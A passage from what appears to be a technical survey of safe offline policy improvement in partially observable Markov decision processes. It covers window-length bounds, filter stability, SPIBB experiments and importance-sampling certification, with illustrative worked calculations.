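Demirci and colleagues refine these results in two directions. They measure the distance between beliefs in a way that takes account of how similar the states are (the Wasserstein distance). Confusing 50% wear with 51% then counts as a small error, which helps when the state is a continuous quantity. They also prove a bound for every possible sequence of observations, not just on average. It requires that each observation has at least some probability $\epsilon$ in every state and that the transition probabilities satisfy a mixing condition with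 a constant $\epsilon_u$. (In a finite problem, $\epsilon_u^2$ can be the smallest ratio between two entries in the same column of the transition table for action $u$.) The error then shrinks by the factor

$$r=\frac{1-\epsilon_u^2\,\epsilon}{1+\epsilon_u^2\,\epsilon}$$

per step, using the action with the smallest $\epsilon_u$. This version covers cases that the overlap condition misses. If the valve switched only 10% of the time, the product of overlaps would be 1.28, but $r$ would be 0.96, so the effect of old information would still fade, if slowly.

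Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, come closest to the method of Simão and colleagues, because they also estimate a model from counts. Their states are windows of the last $m$ observations and the actions between them. They assume that every state can follow every other state with probability at least $\alpha$, whatever the action, and that every observation has probability at least $\beta$ in every state. With $S$ hidden states and rewards between −1 and 1, they set $\rho=S\alpha\beta$ and prove that forgetting the older past costs at most

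$$\frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy of any kind. A second term covers the errors from finite data and computation. More data reduces only that term, and the theorem allows it to shrink only to a level that itself depends on $m$.

For the valve, $S=2$, $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.2$, so $\rho=0.12$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is $1600\times0.88^{m-1}$. All returns lie between −20 and 20, so the error can never exceed 40, and the bound only drops below 40 once the window has 30 observations. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires 59 observations.

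The table compares the window lengths that the three analyses need for an error of at most 1. These are illustrative calculations from the published formulas.

| Analysis of the valve | Guaranteed factor per step | Observations in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | 0.88 | 59 |
| Demirci and colleagues, for every sequence | 0.84 | 48 |
| Kara and Yüksel, on average | 0.64 | 18 |
| Direct calculation for this valve | 0.44 | 11 |

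The last row uses the formula from Jordan and Kamgarpour with the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two beliefs about this valve. Much of the 59 therefore comes from a cautious estimate of how fast beliefs converge. The general formulas use only a few summary numbers, and some of them give longer windows for better sensors. If the sensor were almost perfect, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ would be close to zero and both formulas would give enormous windows, although the latest reading alone would nearly reveal the state.

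Long windows also require an infeasible amount of data. With two observations and two actions, there are about $10^{35}$ windows of length 59. Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem would require more than $10^{130}$ steps of experience to estimate the transition probabilities between these windows. For a fixed window length, though, the requirement grows only with the inverse square of the permitted error, as in an ordinary MDP. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that earlier analyses implied the inverse fourth power.

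Their simulation used windows of one to five steps. A hidden state switches with probability 0.05, and the agent can either probe it, which is 95% reliable but earns nothing, or bet on it. For short windows, the best policy probes once, bets on the result for $m$ steps, and then probes again because the result is no longer in memory. The best achievable return rose with $m$, and the learned policies approached it as the data grew. In this environment $\rho$ is only 0.0025, so at $\gamma=0.95$ the formula requires a window of almost 3,000 steps for an error of 1. The experiment supports the method at short windows, but the bound does not explain why the method worked with them.

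There also appears to be a gap in the proof. Jordan and Kamgarpour define filter stability as a decrease in the distance between any two beliefs at every step, and derive it from their two assumptions. These assumptions hold with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for a valve that switches 10% of the time, but the distance can still grow. If two observers give probabilities of 0% and 10% that the valve is open, a reading of "open" moves them to 31% and 47%. Demirci and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring distance through ratios of probabilities (the Hilbert metric), which shrinks at every step under similar conditions. The general conclusion therefore probably still holds, with different constants. For the valve that switches 30% of the time, the difference shrinks at every step, so the window of 59 is unaffected.

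The result has other limitations for safe policy improvement. Jordan and Kamgarpour collect their data with uniformly random actions, which ensures that every window occurs. A sensible baseline avoids some actions, and an offline learner cannot try them. The guarantee is relative to the optimum, which is stronger than one relative to the baseline, but it requires data about everything. The method has no equivalent of copying the baseline where data are scarce. Its first assumption also rules out hidden states that never change, as in the two-door game, the guessing game and a pump that does not wear.

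Mixing does help with the dependence between samples, which Corollary 1 avoids only through its exact assumption. When the hidden state keeps changing at random, distant parts of a single long trajectory are almost independent, and Jordan and Kamgarpour use a concentration inequality for such processes to bound the estimation error. The ten-pump log does not have this kind of mixing.

### What an imperfect memory adds to the permitted loss

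None of these papers states a $\zeta$-$\delta$ guarantee for a baseline with an approximately sufficient memory. The following derivation combines their reasoning with the proof of Corollary 1.

Suppose that, for every action, any two histories leading to the same node-observation pair have next-observation probabilities that differ by at most $\epsilon_0$ in $L_1$ distance and expected rewards that differ by at most $\epsilon_0V_{\max}$. An estimate computed from the log averages over the histories that the baseline produced. With enough samples, the estimate is within a sampling error $\epsilon$ of the true average, which is within $\epsilon_0$ of the truth for each history. The estimate is therefore within $\epsilon+\epsilon_0$ of the truth for every history that leads to the pair, including those that the new policy makes more common.

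The proof of Corollary 1 then continues with $\epsilon+\epsilon_0$ in place of $\epsilon$. If $\mathcal M$ is the true POMDP, every policy $\pi$ that uses the controller's memory satisfies

$$|\rho(\pi,\mathcal M)-\rho(\pi,\tilde M)|\ \le\ \frac{2(\epsilon+\epsilon_0)V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

As in Corollary 1, the comparison with the baseline doubles the error:

$$\zeta=\frac{4\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\epsilon_0V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\big(\rho(\pi_I,\tilde M)-\rho(\pi_\beta,\tilde M)\big).$$

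More data reduces the first term but not the second. At $\gamma=0.95$, the second term is $80\,\epsilon_0V_{\max}$, so $\epsilon_0$ must be below 0.00125 to keep it under $0.1V_{\max}$. Certifying an improvement requires the gain in the model to exceed both terms, so no amount of data is enough if the gain is smaller than the second term.

This is achievable for the valve. With $V_{\max}=20$, seven remembered readings make the second term less than 1. There are only 128 such windows, because the agent's actions do not affect the valve, so the controller need not store them. Seven is fewer than the 11 in the table because small differences in belief cause even smaller differences in the predicted next reading.

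The derivation gives no useful bound for the pumps. After many flags, the next inspection raises a flag with probability close to 80%, and after many clean results with probability close to 20%, so $\epsilon_0$ is about 1.2. A longer window does not reduce it, because very different histories can still end in the same window. For example, a thousand clean inspections and a thousand flags can both be followed by the same five flags and four clean results. Such histories are very rare and would barely affect an average, which is the advantage of the expected error $L_t$. However, the definition of $L_t$ takes the worst case over all policies, because a small average error under the baseline would not guarantee a small one under the new policy.

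The derivation also shares two problems with Corollary 1. It assumes that every action is well documented, so actions that SPIBB copies from the baseline still need the argument about compound actions. Samples from different histories also no longer come from a single distribution, so bounding the sampling error $\epsilon$ requires an inequality for dependent data instead of Weissman's.

Such calculations are based on the approximate information state, a summary of the history that predicts the reward and its own next value almost correctly. Jordan and Kamgarpour describe their window model as an instance of it. Their proof bounds the difference between a window policy's return in the window model and its true return by $2(1-\rho)^{m-1}/(1-\gamma)^2$. Comparing two policies involves this error once for each, so the bound doubles to $4(1-\rho)^{m-1}/(1-\gamma)^2$, the same as in their comparison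 with the optimum.

Simão and colleagues left relaxing their assumption to future work. They propose replacing the exact test of whether two histories are equivalent with a bisimulation metric, a distance that is zero for equivalent histories and small for similar ones. A bound based on this distance would matter in practice because some of their own test problems do not satisfy the exact assumption.

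### Checking the memory against the log

Logged data can show that a memory is too short. The test takes all records with the same node-observation pair and action, splits them by an earlier event that the controller's memory does not retain, and compares the groups' average rewards and next-observation frequencies. If the memory is sufficient, the groups should differ only by chance.

In the two-door game, the controller that remembers only the last sound fails this check. In about 100 of 1,000 games, the baseline opens a door right after the first sound, and its average reward is −6.5. In the rest, it opens a door later and averages about +6.2. The difference is more than three standard errors, so the user would have reason not to trust the model.

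The check only has to look one step ahead, as long as it covers every pair, because the sufficient condition on controllers involves only the next observation and the immediate reward. Looking back is harder. In the guessing game, a check that splits the records by the last ten observations misses the problem from the eleventh blank on, although the first observation still determines which guess is right. Splitting by the complete history would catch every such case in principle, but it leaves almost every group with a single record.

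Passing the check therefore does not prove that the memory is sufficient. Small differences are also hard to detect. In the valve example, $\epsilon_0$ must be about 0.0006 to keep the second term of $\zeta$ below 1, and distinguishing two groups whose frequencies differ by this little would take tens of millions of records in each. The log contains only histories that the baseline produced. If two facts always occur together under the baseline, as the agent's location and the signal did in the maze with the coloured goals, no split of the records can separate them.

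Filter stability is no easier to verify from a log. Kara and Yüksel call their conditions explicit and testable, but testing them requires knowing the transition and observation probabilities of the hidden states. Someone who can derive these probabilities from engineering knowledge, such as how quickly a valve switches and how often its sensor errs, can calculate how much memory is enough before looking at any data.

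## What did the experiments show?

Simão and colleagues tested the finite-state-controller method in 2023 on three small simulated problems. Two of these problems violate the guarantee's finite-memory assumption at any memory length, so the experiments also show how the method performs when the guarantee does not apply.

### The three problems

| Problem | Hidden information | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
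| CheeseMaze | the agent's location | +1 for reaching the goal, −0.01 otherwise |
| Tiger | which door the tiger is behind | −1 for listening, +10 for the safe door, −100 for the tiger's door |
| Voicemail | whether the user wants to keep a message | −1 for asking, +5 for saving or deleting correctly, −10 for saving wrongly, −20 for deleting wrongly |

In CheeseMaze, the agent starts at a random location and sees only which of the four directions are blocked. Several of the eleven locations look alike, but the agent can usually tell them apart using its previous observation, so the maze nearly satisfies the assumption with a memory of two observations. The exceptions are histories in which the observations are equal, as when the agent walks into a wall and sees the same barriers again. The repeated observation then gives it no new information about its location.

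Tiger and Voicemail are the two problems that violate the assumption. Tiger is the two-door game from the earlier sections. Voicemail is similar because the machine can ask the user repeatedly and sometimes mishears the answer, but its two kinds of mistake carry different penalties.

### How the experiments worked

The baselines came from Q-learning, which treated the last one or two observations as the state and trained for 5,000 episodes. Simão and colleagues then turned the learned values into a random policy with the softmax formula,

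$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\tau Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\tau Q(x,a')}},$$

so that the log would contain a variety of actions. A smaller $\tau$ makes the policy more random. In Tiger, $\tau$ was 0.05, which means that the baseline chose an action it valued 20 points below another about 37% as often. (The formula in the paper's appendix has a minus sign in the exponent. This would favour the worst actions, so it is presumably a misprint.)

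For each baseline, the researchers generated 500 logs at each of 13 sizes, from 1 to 10,000 trajectories. They ran SPIBB on every log with nine count thresholds between 5 and 100. The improved policy's memory held either as many observations as the baseline's or one more. For comparison, they ran Basic RL, which optimises in the same estimated model without having to copy the baseline anywhere. They evaluated each resulting policy over 10,000 simulated episodes, with a discount factor of 0.95 and at most 300 steps per episode.

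For each setting, the paper reports the mean return over the 500 policies, the average of the worst 10% and the average of the worst 1%. The last two are known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. These two averages are related to the permitted failure probability $\delta$ but don't measure it directly. If the worst 50 policies match the baseline on average, fewer than 50 can be below it, so the failure rate is under 10%. If their average is below the baseline's return, the cause could be small losses in all 50 policies or a large loss in just one.

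The worst 1% consists of only five policies, and evaluation error affects it too. In Tiger, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 19 for a policy that opens a door at a lead of two, so the average over 10,000 games has a standard error of about 0.2. Among 500 equally good policies, the five with the worst luck would appear about half a point worse than they are, which means a small dip in this measure is not evidence of a bad policy.

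### Results with two-observation baselines

Basic RL was unreliable in all three problems. On the smaller logs, even its mean return was considerably below the baseline's. In Tiger and Voicemail, its worst-case averages were often too low to appear on the plots.

SPIBB did better than Basic RL in Tiger and Voicemail at every log size. Simão and colleagues think this is probably because SPIBB keeps the baseline's randomness where data are scarce. In the maze, SPIBB reliably beat the baseline even with a threshold of 5, and only the average of the worst 1% dropped.

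In Tiger and Voicemail, SPIBB was slightly unreliable at low thresholds, as both worst-case averages showed. Either a higher threshold or one more remembered observation reduced the problem. In Tiger, for example, SPIBB with a threshold of 5 may rely on an action after six trials. If the agent opens a door six times at a lead of one, it has a 38% chance of never meeting the tiger, in which case a choice worth −6.5 looks like a certain +10. With a threshold of 20, an action needs at least 21 trials, and the chance of never meeting the tiger falls to 3%.

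### More data, worse policy

The most informative result comes from Voicemail with a baseline that reacts only to the latest observation. When the improved policy had the same short memory, SPIBB and Basic RL both converged to deterministic policies with lower returns than the baseline. Neither more data nor raising the threshold from 5 to 50 helped. With one more observation of memory and a threshold of 50, SPIBB improved on the baseline. The preprint says that the larger memory allows SPIBB to improve "reliably", while the conference version makes a slightly weaker claim.

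Simão and colleagues explain that randomness can make up for some missing memory. An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so SPIBB loses nothing by giving all the free probability to a single action. This is no longer true when the state is hidden.

The classic demonstration is in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994). The example has two hidden states that look identical to the agent. Action A is correct in one state and action B in the other. The correct action earns $+R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns $-R$ and leaves it where it is. For $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are as follows:

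| Policy | Return, depending on the starting state |
|---|---|
| Always choose the same action | −18 or −20 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | +18 or +20 |

An agent that always chooses the same action soon gets stuck in the state where that action loses. Choosing by coin flip gets it out half of the time. The gap between the coin flip and the best deterministic memoryless policy grows in proportion to $R$, so it can be arbitrarily large. But the coin flip still does much worse than a policy with memory, as the last row shows. An agent that remembers its last action knows the state exactly, because after A it is always in the state where B is rewarded, and vice versa.

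SPIBB fails on this example if, for instance, the baseline has no memory and chooses A 60% of the time. Because the baseline chooses B less often, it spends 60% of its time in the state where B is rewarded, so the average reward in the log is +0.2 for B and −0.2 for A. In the estimated model, always choosing B returns +4, compared with about −0.8 for the baseline. With enough data, SPIBB therefore switches to B at every step, and the true return is −18 or −20.

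### The same failure in Voicemail

A similar calculation reproduces the pattern in Voicemail. It uses the paper's rewards, but the other numbers are illustrative. The user wants to keep 65% of messages, the machine hears 80% of answers correctly, and there is no discounting. The baseline always asks first. If it hears "keep", it saves the message. If it hears "delete", it deletes the message half the time and otherwise asks again. Its average reward is 0.14 per message.

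No deterministic policy that reacts only to the latest answer does as well as the baseline. The best one saves every message without asking and earns −0.25. Asking once and obeying the answer earns −0.30, because after a single "delete" there is a 32% chance that the user wants to keep the message, and the penalty for deleting it is then 20. The baseline sometimes asks again, so it makes some of its deletions after two or more "delete" answers, when they are much safer. A deterministic policy without memory can't do this, because it either deletes at the first "delete" or never deletes after a "delete" answer.

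In the log, deleting after "delete" earns −0.91 on average. Asking again leads to "keep" 34% of the time, and saving after "keep" earns +2.48 on average. Asking again therefore looks better, and SPIBB always chooses it. The new policy never deletes anything and asks until it observes "keep", however many times the user has said "delete".

| Policy | Return in the estimated model | True return |
|---|---|---|
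| Baseline | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| SPIBB, latest answer only | 0.28 | −2.81 |
| SPIBB, last two answers | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The +2.48 figure is misleading because it comes mostly from messages where the first answer was "keep". Saving after "delete" and then "keep" scores below zero on average. A controller that stores the previous answer separates these cases. In its log, deleting averages −2.93 after a first "delete" but +3.20 after at least two in a row. The SPIBB policy then asks a second time and deletes only if the answer is "delete" again.

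The example also suggests why raising the threshold does not solve the problem. A log of 1,000 messages contains about 306 deletions after "delete" and about as many repeated questions, so SPIBB could still make the mistake even with a threshold of 100. With 100 messages and a threshold of 50, both counts would be too low, and SPIBB would safely copy the baseline. Increasing the log to 1,000 messages at that same threshold would then make the policy worse, because SPIBB could depart from the baseline.

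The missing randomness is therefore only part of the explanation. As in the two-door game without the lead, the estimated model is also wrong about the new policy, because it merges situations that this policy encounters in different proportions.

### How common is this?

Other small examples show that randomness can help. In one from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the agent can't tell three hidden states apart and has two actions. One action earns −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state, and the other always earns −0.5. The best fixed policy without memory chooses the second action about 39% of the time. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives a POMDP in which an optimal policy for reaching a target needs either finite memory or randomness.

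It is less clear how often this matters in larger problems. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* cites several studies in which random memoryless policies did better than deterministic ones, but also experiments by Cohen and Parmentier (2023) that cast doubt on how general the advantage is. The advantage seems to depend heavily on the structure of the problem. In Tiger, for example, an agent that remembers only the last sound gains nothing by sometimes waiting.

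A longer memory reduces the need for randomness. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* cites a result by Yu and Bertsekas (2008) that deterministic policies with a long enough finite history can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy for the POMDP. This agrees with the Voicemail experiment, where one more observation was enough. The result doesn't establish how much memory another problem would need.

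### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison with Basic RL is convincing for these problems because it covers many log sizes and thresholds, with 500 logs for each size, and includes worst-case averages, which show failures that could be missed by looking only at the mean. The Voicemail result is also credible because the theory predicts this kind of failure and simple calculations reproduce it.

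The experiments provide much less evidence about realistic applications. Tiger and Voicemail each have one hidden fact with two possible values, and the maze has eleven locations. The logs came from simulators that recorded everything the baseline used, so the problems with missing memory and confounding could not arise. Almost all the results are in plots rather than tables, so it is hard to tell exactly how large the gains and losses were.

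The 500 repetitions also vary only the log. There appears to be one baseline for each problem and memory length, six in total. These baselines may have been easy to improve because they came from Q-learning on observations. Singh and colleagues prove that, with a fixed exploring policy, this method converges to values that depend on that policy, and they conjecture that it generally misses the best deterministic memoryless policy. The softmax step then deliberately added more mistakes. A maintenance schedule that engineers have refined for years would leave less room for improvement, and earlier experiments in fully observable problems suggest that unconstrained learning is most dangerous when the baseline is good.

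None of the results tests the guarantee. The thresholds of 5 to 100 are far too low for a meaningful guarantee, and its assumption fails in two of the three problems. The experiments do support a practical rule of using SPIBB with a modest threshold and enough memory, but they don't show how to choose either from a single log. Simão and colleagues could see which settings worked because they evaluated every policy in a simulator, which an offline user doesn't have. Basic RL is also the only other learning algorithm in the comparison, so the results don't show whether SPIBB is better than other cautious methods.

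Simão and colleagues published their code and ran each experiment on a single processor core, so the tests should be easy to repeat. But no independent replication or test on larger partially observable problems appears to have been published by October 2026. The later papers by Engelen and colleagues and by Galesloot and colleagues, which each share an author with the 2023 paper, study problems with observed states instead.

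The closest later experiment, in Wang's *The Certification Exponent* (2026), also uses Tiger and allows policies that depend on the whole history. Wang's method determines how many logged games are needed to show that a proposed policy is better than the one that produced the log, but it does not compute an improved policy.

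## Can an improvement be certified without a model of the environment?

The finite-state-controller method relies on an estimated model, which can be wrong if the controller's memory is too short. Importance sampling, which reweights complete logged trajectories, needs neither a model nor an assumption about memory. As shown earlier, its estimates can be wrong when the baseline acts on a hidden state, but they are correct on average in any POMDP if the log is unconfounded.

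### Why the unknown terms cancel

Let $h_t$ be the history up to and including the observation at step $t$, and $d(s_1,z_1)$ the probability of the first state and observation. Under a policy $\pi$, a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps, including its hidden states, has probability

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;\times\; d(s_1,z_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,O(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

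The policy appears only in the first product. Everything after it describes the environment and is the same for the candidate $\pi$ and the baseline $\pi_\beta$. Dividing one trajectory probability by the other therefore cancels all the unknown terms and leaves the weight

$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr^{\pi}(\tau)}{\Pr^{\pi_\beta}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid h_t)} .$$

Let $G(\tau)$ be the discounted sum of the logged rewards. The estimate of the candidate's return is the average of $w(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over the log. It is unbiased because multiplying by $w$ turns the baseline's probability for each trajectory into the candidate's:

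$$\sum_\tau \Pr{}^{\pi_\beta}(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau\Pr{}^{\pi}(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

In the two-door game, the misleading candidate listened once and then opened the opposite door. The baseline, which counts its lead, did this in 10% of games. Those games get a weight of $1/0.1=10$ and all others a weight of 0. With 1,000 games, the estimate is −7.5 on average, with a standard error of about 4. The true return is −7.5, whereas the model that ignored the lead predicted +3.97. (The two-door figures in this section are again illustrative calculations.)

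The calculation requires the baseline's actual probabilities. If someone used 40.6%, which is how often the baseline opens a door after any given sound, instead of the 10% that applies after the first sound, the estimate would be about −1.8. The weights would average 0.25, which would be a warning sign because correct weights average 1.

The baseline can have a memory, even one it updates at random, as long as its action probabilities given the history are available. A recurrent neural network also works, because replaying the log through it gives these probabilities directly, without extracting a finite controller.

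The baseline must also give positive probability to every action the candidate may take. If the candidate is the best policy for the two doors, it waits for a lead of three, but the baseline always opens a door at two. Every logged game then ends with an opening that the candidate would not make, so all the weights are zero. If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, missing actions can only lower the expected estimate. A lower bound on the candidate's return therefore remains valid, though here it would be useless.

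### From an estimate to a guarantee

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a particular log. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a lower bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The difficulty is that a few trajectories may have enormous weights. Their solution is to cap each weighted return at some value $c$. Since the returns are rescaled to be non-negative, capping can only reduce their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true return. Writing $Y_i=\min\{w(\tau_i)G(\tau_i),c\}$ and $V$ for the sample variance of these values, the bound is

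$$\rho(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

A low cap $c$ discards much of the return, while a high one makes the second term of the bound large. Thomas and colleagues choose $c$ using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest.

They tested this on a simplified version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak engine must get a car up a hill, with 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was about $10^{9.4}$, or 2.5 billion, but the largest they observed was about 316. The average was 0.191. Inequalities that depend on the largest possible value gave absurd results:

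| Inequality | 95% lower bound on a return between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| With capped returns | 0.154 |

A more realistic test used an advertising simulator built from a large company's website data. The baseline earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory, and the new policy 0.086. Certifying with 95% confidence that the new policy was better took two million trajectories, and the lower bound on its performance was still only 0.077. Collecting that much data was feasible for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but would not be for most maintenance logs. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) considers the method unusable in robotics for lack of data.

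### Accept the candidate or keep the baseline

Safe policy improvement requires finding a candidate policy as well as evaluating it. Using the same data for the search and the test would invalidate the bound. A search considers many policies, and if each test wrongly approves a bad policy with probability up to $\delta$, testing just two can raise the risk to $2\delta$.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses one fifth of the logged trajectories to choose a single candidate policy and the other four fifths to compute a lower bound on its return. If the bound reaches a required level of performance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the baseline. If the required level is the baseline's true return, this satisfies the promise of safe policy improvement with $\zeta=0$. In the paper's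 experiments, the required level was an estimate of that return, which has some error.

The search favours candidates that seem likely to pass. With little data, it can also be restricted to mixtures of the form $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_\beta$, with $\alpha$ chosen by cross-validation within the first part of the log. On Mountain Car, the method found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when the search was restricted to these mixtures.

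Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate bounds. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the average's variability by resampling the data. They call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe" because the approximations can push the error rate above $\delta$. When they applied the method repeatedly, collecting new data with each improved policy, they found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories using the bootstrap. On Mountain Car, all versions approved bad policies less than 0.6% of the time, and the limit was 5%.

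Repeated use increases the risk of a bad approval more than the original paper stated. It gave the probability of at least one bad approval in $k$ rounds as at most $2\delta$, which Thomas (2017) corrects to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With $\delta=0.05$, the risk over ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

This kind of guarantee can require far less data, as in the two-door game. Suppose the candidate policy never opens early, which earns 3.99 against the baseline's 2.50. It differs from the baseline only at a lead of one, where it always listens and the baseline listens 90% of the time. Each such decision multiplies the weight by only $1/0.9$. If games are cut off after 20 steps and the baseline's return is known, the candidate would pass an exact test 95% of the time with roughly 27,000 test games. A t-test would need about 2,000. Corollary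 1 required about ten billion for the discounted version of the game.

The difference is that the test considers one candidate and uses the variance observed in the data, while Corollary 1 has to cover the worst case for every policy SPIBB might have returned.

The test also treats each trajectory as a single sample, so inspecting ten pumps 1,000 times each gives ten samples. The dependence between inspections that caused errors in the controller method therefore does not invalidate the test. However, the trajectories must be independent of each other, and Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes.

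### Do the theorems cover policies with memory?

Simão and colleagues describe earlier work as limited to memoryless policies, which is accurate for the published results. The two 2015 papers extend their results to POMDPs by replacing states with observations, one for "reactive policies" and the other for "state-free policies".

Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, make the same restriction. Using HOL4, a program that checks proofs line by line, they prove that the unknown terms cancel, that the estimate is unbiased, and that Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid confidence bound. The proof covers discrete choices, continuous choices, and mixtures of the two, such as an insulin dose that varies randomly but is cut off at a maximum, so that some doses have positive probability and the rest vary continuously.

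The proof settles the mathematics, but doubts remain about using it in practice. It does not cover the software that would compute the estimates, which Yeager and colleagues leave to future work. The bound it verifies is also the one that gave −5,831,000 on Mountain Car.

The argument does not require memoryless policies. The cancellation above used $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ throughout, and it works for any dependence on the history. The general case also reduces to the published one if we add the history so far to the hidden state and let each observation reveal that history in full. A policy with memory in the original POMDP is then a memoryless policy in the new one, so the existing theorems apply. This reduction is an inference from the definitions, but Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, also note that importance sampling applies directly under partial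 observability because it does not use states.

### The cost of a long horizon

The main weakness of importance sampling is that the weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision. If each ratio can be as large as 2, the weight after 20 decisions can reach $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$.

Such weights occur when a baseline chooses between two actions at random and the candidate always picks a particular one. Only about one trajectory in a million then matches the candidate throughout, so a log of 10,000 trajectories has a 99% chance of containing no match. If there is no match, the estimate is zero however good the candidate is.

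Jiang and Xie give the general rate. If no ratio exceeds $C$, the error is, up to a constant, at most

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^{H}}{n}\log\frac1\delta}\,,$$

so the required number of trajectories grows in proportion to $C^H$. They call this the "curse of horizon". It is mild only when the candidate stays close to the baseline. If the candidate follows the baseline 90% of the time and the preferred action 10% of the time, the ratio in the last example falls from 2 to 1.1, and the largest weight after 20 steps from a million to 6.7. Over the 90 steps that matter for the pumps, even a ratio of 1.1 compounds to more than 5,000.

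Better estimators reduce the variance without removing this growth. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill extend the doubly robust estimator, which combines importance weights with approximate predictions of the return. The errors of their estimators were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. But Jiang and Xie note that this family of estimators depends on the horizon in broadly the same way as the basic version.

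In an MDP, other methods avoid the product of per-step probability ratios by comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Suppose there is one state, with two actions that the baseline chooses with equal probability. The candidate can take its preferred action at most twice as often as the baseline does, so the ratio of these frequencies is at most 2 whatever the horizon. The number of possible action sequences does not matter, because they all pass through the same state.

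Treating the history as the state loses this advantage. Each history can arise in only one way, so the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies is

$$\frac{\Pr^{\pi}(h_t)}{\Pr^{\pi_\beta}(h_t)}=\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid h_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i\mid h_i)},$$

which is the same product as before. Jiang and Xie and Zhang and Jiang both make this point. The controller method escapes it by merging histories into node-observation pairs, which many trajectories share, and that is where its assumption about memory comes in.

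Another way to avoid the product is to fit a full POMDP model. Zhang and Jiang showed in 2025 that this can avoid the exponential scaling under certain conditions on what the observations reveal.

### Combining the two routes

| | Importance-sampling test | Finite-state-controller method |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about memory | none | node-observation pairs behave like MDP states |
| Baseline's action probabilities | must be known for each history | can be estimated from frequencies |
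| Data needed as the horizon grows | exponential in the worst case | grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ |
| When evidence is insufficient | rejects the whole candidate | copies the baseline for the actions concerned |

The last row reflects an objection Petrik and colleagues raised to all-or-nothing methods. A candidate policy may contain one well-supported improvement and several doubtful changes, and these methods discard them all if the candidate fails the test.

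The two methods can be combined. Thomas and colleagues note that any offline learning algorithm can supply the candidate policy, so one could run SPIBB on the first part of the log and test the resulting policy on the second. SPIBB never introduces actions that the baseline does not take, so the condition on positive probabilities holds. If the controller's memory is too short, the candidate may be poor, but the certificate remains valid.

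The modified guessing game shows the benefit. There, SPIBB was misled into always waiting and then guessing 0, which earns 0 on average against the baseline's 1.1. The baseline waits 20% of the time after seeing "1" and 80% of the time after seeing "0", so the logged games in which it waits get weights of 5 and 1.25. The first kind makes up 10% of the log and loses 2 per game, while the second makes up 40% and earns 2. The estimate is therefore

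$$0.1\times5\times(-2)+0.4\times1.25\times2=0,$$

which is correct. With 100 test games, its standard error is about 0.35, so a t-test would almost certainly reject the policy.

How well this works over long horizons depends on how much SPIBB changes the baseline. Wherever SPIBB copies the baseline, the ratio is 1 and the weight stays the same. But SPIBB gives all the free probability to one action, which can produce large ratios. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, switching to the second action gives a ratio of $0.99/0.19=5.2$, and three such decisions in a trajectory give a weight of about 141. Mixing the SPIBB policy with the baseline before the test would lower these ratios but also make the improvement smaller.

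## What must observations reveal for a memory-based policy to be evaluated from logs?

Certifying an improvement requires estimating the new policy's performance from the baseline's data alone, a problem called off-policy evaluation. Jiang and Xie contrast it with ordinary machine learning, where testing is easy. One can measure an image classifier's error rate by running it on images it has not seen and counting the mistakes. With 10,000 images, the measured rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, however complicated the classifier is. A policy has no equally simple test, because its choices affect what happens next. The closest equivalent is importance sampling, but the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

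The alternative is to fit a complete POMDP, including its hidden states, to the log and run the new policy in the fitted model. This can only work if the log contains enough information about the hidden states.

### What the past and the future must show

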